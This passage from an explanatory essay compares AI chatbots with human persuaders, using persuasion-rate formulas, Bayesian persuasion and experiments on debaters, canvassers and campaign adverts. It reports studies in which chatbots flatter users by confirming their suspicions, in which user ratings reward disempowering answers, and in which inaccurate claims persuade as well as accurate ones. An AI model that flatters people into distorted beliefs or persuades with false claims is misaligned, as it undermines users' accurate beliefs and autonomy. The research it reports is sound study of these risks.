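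The model describes how often people follow advice and explicitly leaves out changes in what they want, so it applies more directly to Ben's trust in a chatbot's figures than to Clara's new concern for children's safety. It also doesn't cover people who use advice to form a different plan, such as a driver who infers from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and picks another route.

### Evidence from real conversations

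Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful reliance in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.) They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Ben would therefore be disempowered if invented figures changed his mind, but not if accurate ones did. This definition covers what happens to people rather than what they are able to do, so it doesn't measure power in the sense used here.

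A single conversation rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user handing over moral decisions. They used Claude models to rate the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
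|---|---|
| severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| signs that a user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first would mean 76,000 cases daily. The lower two rows probably underestimate the problem, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. Moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

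In the cases that could distort beliefs, the chatbot rarely invented facts. More often, users sought confirmation of what they already suspected, and the chatbot flattered them by agreeing. A chatbot that agreed with everyone would push users in different directions, so it might barely change an election result, unlike one that pushed them all the same way. The direction would depend on what each user chose to ask, though the developer's training would determine how readily the chatbot agreed.

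In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or made value judgements that weren't their own, probably because many of them had come to regret it.

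A developer that trained a model to maximise such ratings could therefore encourage disempowerment without meaning to. Developers use preference models in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of disempowering ones.

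## Whether persuasive capacity can be compared across persuaders

Suppose Anna and the town's chatbot both try to persuade residents to support closing the street, and the council wants to know which is more persuasive. A randomised experiment could measure the effect of each, but the winner may change with the unit of measurement or the mix of residents. The council would also have to decide what a fair contest is, since the chatbot types faster than Anna, but she can knock on doors.

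### Points and persuasion rates

Economists often compare persuaders by their persuasion rate, the share of people not already convinced whom a message convinces, among those it reaches. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give this formula for outcomes with two possibilities, such as supporting a proposal or not:

$$f=100\times\frac{y_T-y_C}{e_T-e_C}\times\frac{1}{1-y_0}$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treated group and the control group who do what the persuader wants, and $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who receive the message. $y_0$ is the share who would do it if nobody received the message. Researchers often can't observe $y_0$, so they use $y_C$ instead, which works well if the message reaches few people in the control group or has little effect.

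The rate can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, no one in the control groups receives a message:

| Persuader | Support without the message | Support with it | Share reached | Gain | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 46% | 50% | 6 points | 20% |
| Q | 80% | 85% | 100% | 5 points | 25% |

P gains more points, but Q convinces a higher share of the unconvinced people it reaches. P's six points all come from the half of the group that got the message, so P convinced 12 of every 100 people reached. Of those 100, 60 were unconvinced beforehand, which makes P's rate 20%. Q convinced 5 of every 100, but only 20 were unconvinced beforehand, which makes its rate 25%. A campaign that needs votes will care about the points, while the rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how a message affects unconvinced people.

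Media effects that differ widely in percentage points can have similar persuasion rates. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that the arrival of Fox News on American cable systems raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 percentage points, a persuasion rate of 11.6%, and that access to the independent channel NTV in Russia moved votes by 2.2 points, a rate of 10.2%. In another of their examples, a women's clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues instead of 12 over eight months. Purchases rose by 14% among infrequent buyers and 5% among frequent ones, but the persuasion rate was higher for the frequent buyers, at 7.0% against 4.3%. The percentage increases count purchases, whereas the persuasion rate here is based on how many customers bought anything at all.

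*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal rate as the probability that someone acts with the message, given that she would not have acted without it, and shows that the usual formula often overstates it. The formula can overstate P's rate because it treats the people P reached as if they had started out like everyone else. If only 20% of them supported the closure beforehand, compared with 60% of the others, P convinced 12 out of 80 unconvinced people, a rate of 15%. If 60% of them supported it beforehand, P convinced 12 out of 40, a rate of 30%, which is higher than Q's. The formula also uses net changes, so a message that wins ten supporters and loses four gets the same rate as one that wins six and loses none.

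Close rankings of persuaders can also change easily depending on whether an experiment measures how far views move on a scale or how many people end up on the persuader's side. If Ben moves from 30 to 40 out of 100, he is still an opponent, while a smaller move from 48 to 52 makes him a supporter. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had chatbots argue against a higher minimum wage. On a five-point scale, Grok 4 was the least persuasive of four models. When the researchers instead counted how many people took the chatbot's side, Grok 4 came out ahead of GPT-4.1, by 12.7 points to 11.7, though that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

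### Different audiences and issues

Agreeing on a unit isn't enough if persuaders do well with different people. Suppose an AI system moves younger residents by 8 points and older residents by 2, while a canvasser moves them by 4 and 6. Their average effects depend on the weight of each group:

| Weight on younger / older residents | AI system | Canvasser |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 70 / 30 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
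| 30 / 70 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

The persuaders tie if the two groups have equal weights. Otherwise, their order depends on which group is larger. If all the residents vote on the closure, group size is a natural weight because each person has one vote. If the groups live in different towns and face different decisions, the data don't supply the weights. Similarly, there is no fixed way to compare authority across groups that don't influence each other.

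Some rankings need no weights. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the effects of two persuaders, A and B, for each combination $k$ of audience and issue, and let $w_k$ be its weight. Then

$$\sum_k w_k a_k\ \ge\ \sum_k w_k b_k\ \text{ for all weights } w_k\ge 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a_k\ge b_k\ \text{ for every } k$$

Persuader A ranks above persuader B without weights on audiences and issues only if A does at least as well with every audience on every issue, and better in at least one case. If B is ahead anywhere, someone who cares enough about that audience and issue can reasonably put B first. Many pairs of persuaders may therefore have no order until someone chooses weights.

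Such reversals might be rare. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, claims that persuasive information moves everyone's views in the same direction and by about the same amount. If that is right, the figures of 8 and 2 are unrealistic for a single message, and a persuader's effect on one audience is a good guide to its effect on another. But a persuader can still have better material on some issues than on others, and in a conversation the two groups may hear different messages.

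Persuasion attempts can also differ in more than audience and issue. The political scientist Druckman's framework adds the speaker, content, medium, outcome and setting, which includes competition from other persuaders and the passage of time. Anyone who claims that one persuader is better than another has to hold these factors constant or say how they differed.

### The limit set by a rational audience

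The most a persuader can achieve depends partly on what the audience already believes. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculate this limit for a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result.

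Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, implicates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it implicates is guilty with probability 0.5, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

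He can't do better, because the judge's beliefs after the investigation must average out to her belief before it:

$$0.6\times 0.5+0.4\times 0=0.3$$

The judge convicts only when her belief in guilt is at least 0.5, and her beliefs must average 0.3, so she can convict in at most 60% of cases. More generally, if she starts with a belief of $p$ and convicts only when it reaches a higher level $t$, the highest possible conviction rate is $p/t$. A judge who also started at 0.3 but had to be 90% sure would convict at most a third of defendants. A prosecutor who wins a third of his cases before her is doing as well as anyone could, and may be no less skilled than one who wins 60% before the more lenient judge. The difference in their conviction rates would mostly reflect how sure each judge has to be.

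The limit applies to beliefs, so it fits Ben's change of mind about the shops better than Clara's new concern for children's safety. DellaVigna and Gentzkow distinguish belief-based models of persuasion from preference-based ones, in which a message affects behaviour without changing beliefs. The rule that beliefs must average out to their starting point does not limit that kind of effect.

### Credibility and information

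Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal the result. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption. In its model, an official report is genuine with some probability and is otherwise a message the sender chooses. The audience can't tell which it has received. The probability that the report is genuine measures the sender's credibility.

Suppose the prosecutor writes "guilty" whenever the report isn't genuine, and the judge knows how often this happens.

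| Chance that the report is genuine | Innocent defendants whom the best investigation implicates | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 60% |
| 80% | 29% | 60% |
| 60% | 5% | 60% |
| 50% | none would be few enough | 0% |

As his credibility falls, the prosecutor can still get 60% of defendants convicted by choosing a more rigorous investigation to make up for the reports he fakes. Below about 57% credibility, even a perfect investigation isn't enough. At 50%, "guilty" reports name all 30 guilty defendants and 35 innocent ones, so the judge ignores the reports and acquits everyone. The drop is sudden because there is one judge with one threshold, and it would probably be gradual with a more varied audience. But credibility clearly doesn't simply multiply skill, since a small loss of trust can have no effect on one persuader's success and end another's.

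Real audiences differ in how well they allow for a speaker's motives. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study of stock analysts whose employers also sold investment banking services to the companies the analysts covered. These analysts recommended buying shares more often than independent analysts did. Large investors ignored their advice to buy, while small investors followed it, so the same analyst persuaded one audience and not the other. The prosecutor's limit doesn't apply when people take biased reports at face value. A judge who believed every "guilty" report could end up convicting everyone.

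A persuader's measured effect also depends on what the audience already knows. In a study of advertising for a new yogurt, seeing one more advert a week had the same effect as a ten-cent price cut on households that had never bought the yogurt. The effect on households that had tried it was a fifth as large and not clearly different from zero. A persuader tested on a subject unfamiliar to the audience will look better than an equally good one tested on a familiar subject.

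### AI systems against expert humans

The most direct comparison of human and AI persuaders has them discuss the same issues with the same audience. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something other than politics.

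| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| the best from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could earn bonuses for each conversation and prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who opposed the proposal at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group, so counting converts instead of points gives the same order.

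In a fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The results on political views didn't guarantee this, because earlier research had found that AI systems' effects on views and on actions can be unrelated. The researchers therefore gave the model a different prompt, which told it to explain what a donation achieves.

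The contest between human and AI persuaders was only partly equal. Both communicated by text, in conversations of two to ten turns. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so the label could not help or hurt either side. They also assigned participants at random, and neither side had to find people willing to talk. Participants assigned to a human waited longer for a partner, but this did not affect the AI systems' lead. Incentives can't be equal in any meaningful sense, because a model doesn't work harder for a bonus. The researchers could only pay the humans well enough to make lack of effort an unlikely explanation for the AI systems' lead.

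The debaters and the AI systems had the same number of turns, but the debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI systems replied almost instantly with 294. When the researchers made the AI systems write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, and the true difference is probably within about 1.7 points either way. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, those who made more claims tended to be more persuasive.

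Whether the restricted contest is fairer depends on the question. Restricting the AI system is necessary to compare how well each side argues with the same number of words, but it doesn't show what a campaign could achieve with the system, because a campaign wouldn't restrict it. The AI system's lead seems to come from how much information it can deliver, which is part of its capacity even if people don't usually call that eloquence.

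The audience in these experiments was unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. So the scores measure how well these persuaders could persuade people who struggled to check their claims, and the persuaders might rank differently with a better-informed audience.

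### Average performance and the best possible

An experiment gives only a lower limit on persuasive capacity, because the persuader might have been able to do better. To see how much better the debaters could do, the researchers gave them eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI system, read its prompt, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The debaters then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. This suggests they were already fairly close to their limit in this medium.

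A group average could also hide a few exceptionally persuasive people. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual humans was 9.9 points, below the AI systems' average of 13.9. These estimates pull each person towards their group's average, which is sensible when someone has had only about 20 conversations but makes exceptional persuaders harder to detect. Without this adjustment, three estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than the roughly 16 expected from chance alone.

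AI systems have untapped potential as well. Chen and colleagues gave each model either a plain instruction to persuade or the prompt to use information that had worked best in the *Science* experiments. Averaged over their two issues, the results were:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

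Grok 4 is slightly more persuasive than GPT-4.1 on average, but GPT-4.1 is ahead if each model gets the prompt that suits it. Neither gap is statistically reliable. The drop in GPT-4.1's score with the information prompt is reliable, so a test that used only that prompt would have underestimated the model. The higher of two noisy results also tends to overestimate the true effect, so researchers should choose the best prompt with one group of people and measure its effect with another.

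### What it costs to persuade a voter

Everyone in these experiments had already agreed to take part, whereas campaigns have to spend money to find an audience and get its attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to include that cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They first compared chatbots with videos in two survey experiments with 10,417 participants. One compared a chatbot arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges with a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained a month later. The other experiment compared chatbots with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbots had no consistent advantage.

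This comparison controlled for less than the contest with debaters did. The researchers paid participants in every condition and assigned them at random, so both kinds of persuader had a captive audience. But the conversations were in text and took longer than the adverts, which were 30-second videos. In the first experiment, some chatbots said they were AI systems and others claimed to be human, which made no detectable difference.

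The researchers then estimated the cost of each additional supporter:

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| chatbot, people recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| chatbot, paid volunteers from Meta adverts | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| chatbot, unpaid volunteers from Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |

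The study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the cost per voter in the published version is $48 to $75 for chatbots and $100 for traditional methods.

The third column explains most of the difference. People pay less attention to adverts in real life than in a survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect would remain outside the survey. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1% for the advert and assumed the chatbot would keep its whole effect. With the median answer, the advert's effect would be 0.7 points and its cost about $7 per voter, far below the chatbot's. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its lowest cost to about $340. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's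 effect outside the survey. Their low figure for adverts is defensible, since campaign messages often achieve little, but their ranking is unreliable because it reverses when the same discount is applied to both.

Newer models make the comparison more favorable to the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI's Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) reported that GPT-3's written arguments were about as persuasive as human ones. In the first of Chen and colleagues' newer experiments, run in August 2025, four more recent models raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. If the lasting effect grew in the same proportion, the chatbot's lowest cost would fall from $48 to about $32. That saving is useful but much smaller than the effect of changing the discount.

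### Getting people to listen

Cost per voter is also a poor guide to how many voters a method can reach. Chen and colleagues note that a month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people, which at their low estimate would win about 21,000 votes. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes.

Meta's adverts can reach many more people, but few of them respond. Of 8,253 people who saw the offer of a dollar for talking to the chatbot, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote it at least two messages. A 5-point effect on 0.9% of people averages less than 0.05 points across everyone who saw the offer, which is about the same as the advert's effect even after the 99% discount. The chatbot's effect was much larger in the survey experiments because participants had to talk to it.

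A persuader's ability to get a conversation may be unrelated to their skill in conducting one. A mediocre speaker with a television programme can change more votes than a brilliant one with no audience. It makes sense to report the effect per conversation and the number of conversations separately, because a measure that combines them applies only to a particular persuader with particular access to an audience.

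### The comparisons that hold up

In text conversations, the AI systems rank above the humans almost regardless of how issues and groups of participants are weighted. Their lead was statistically significant on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups that the researchers examined. The AI systems also led when persuasion was measured in converts instead of points. Five to ten months later, they were still ahead, but by only 1.5 points, as their effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The result for donations is less durable, since neither the AI systems nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

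This ranking applies to strangers who have agreed to a text conversation and face no limit on how much their partner writes. When both write at the same speed and length, the best human group and the AI systems tie. The newer chatbots' lead over short campaign video adverts seems solid for people who have to pay attention to both, at least on the tuition policy. On the minimum wage, a technical fault meant the researchers had to take the advert's effect from an earlier study and adjust it for differences between the participants. The cost estimates don't support any ranking of chatbots and adverts.

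None of this shows whether Anna is more persuasive than the town's chatbot. She talks face to face with two colleagues who know her, about a street they all use. The researchers who tested the debaters caution that people may be more persuasive with an audience that already trusts them, and that speech differs from text in more than speed. A comparison would require many committees like hers, with some hearing from a trusted colleague and others consulting the chatbot on the same question for the same length of time. Even then, the result would apply only to committees that had agreed to consult the chatbot.
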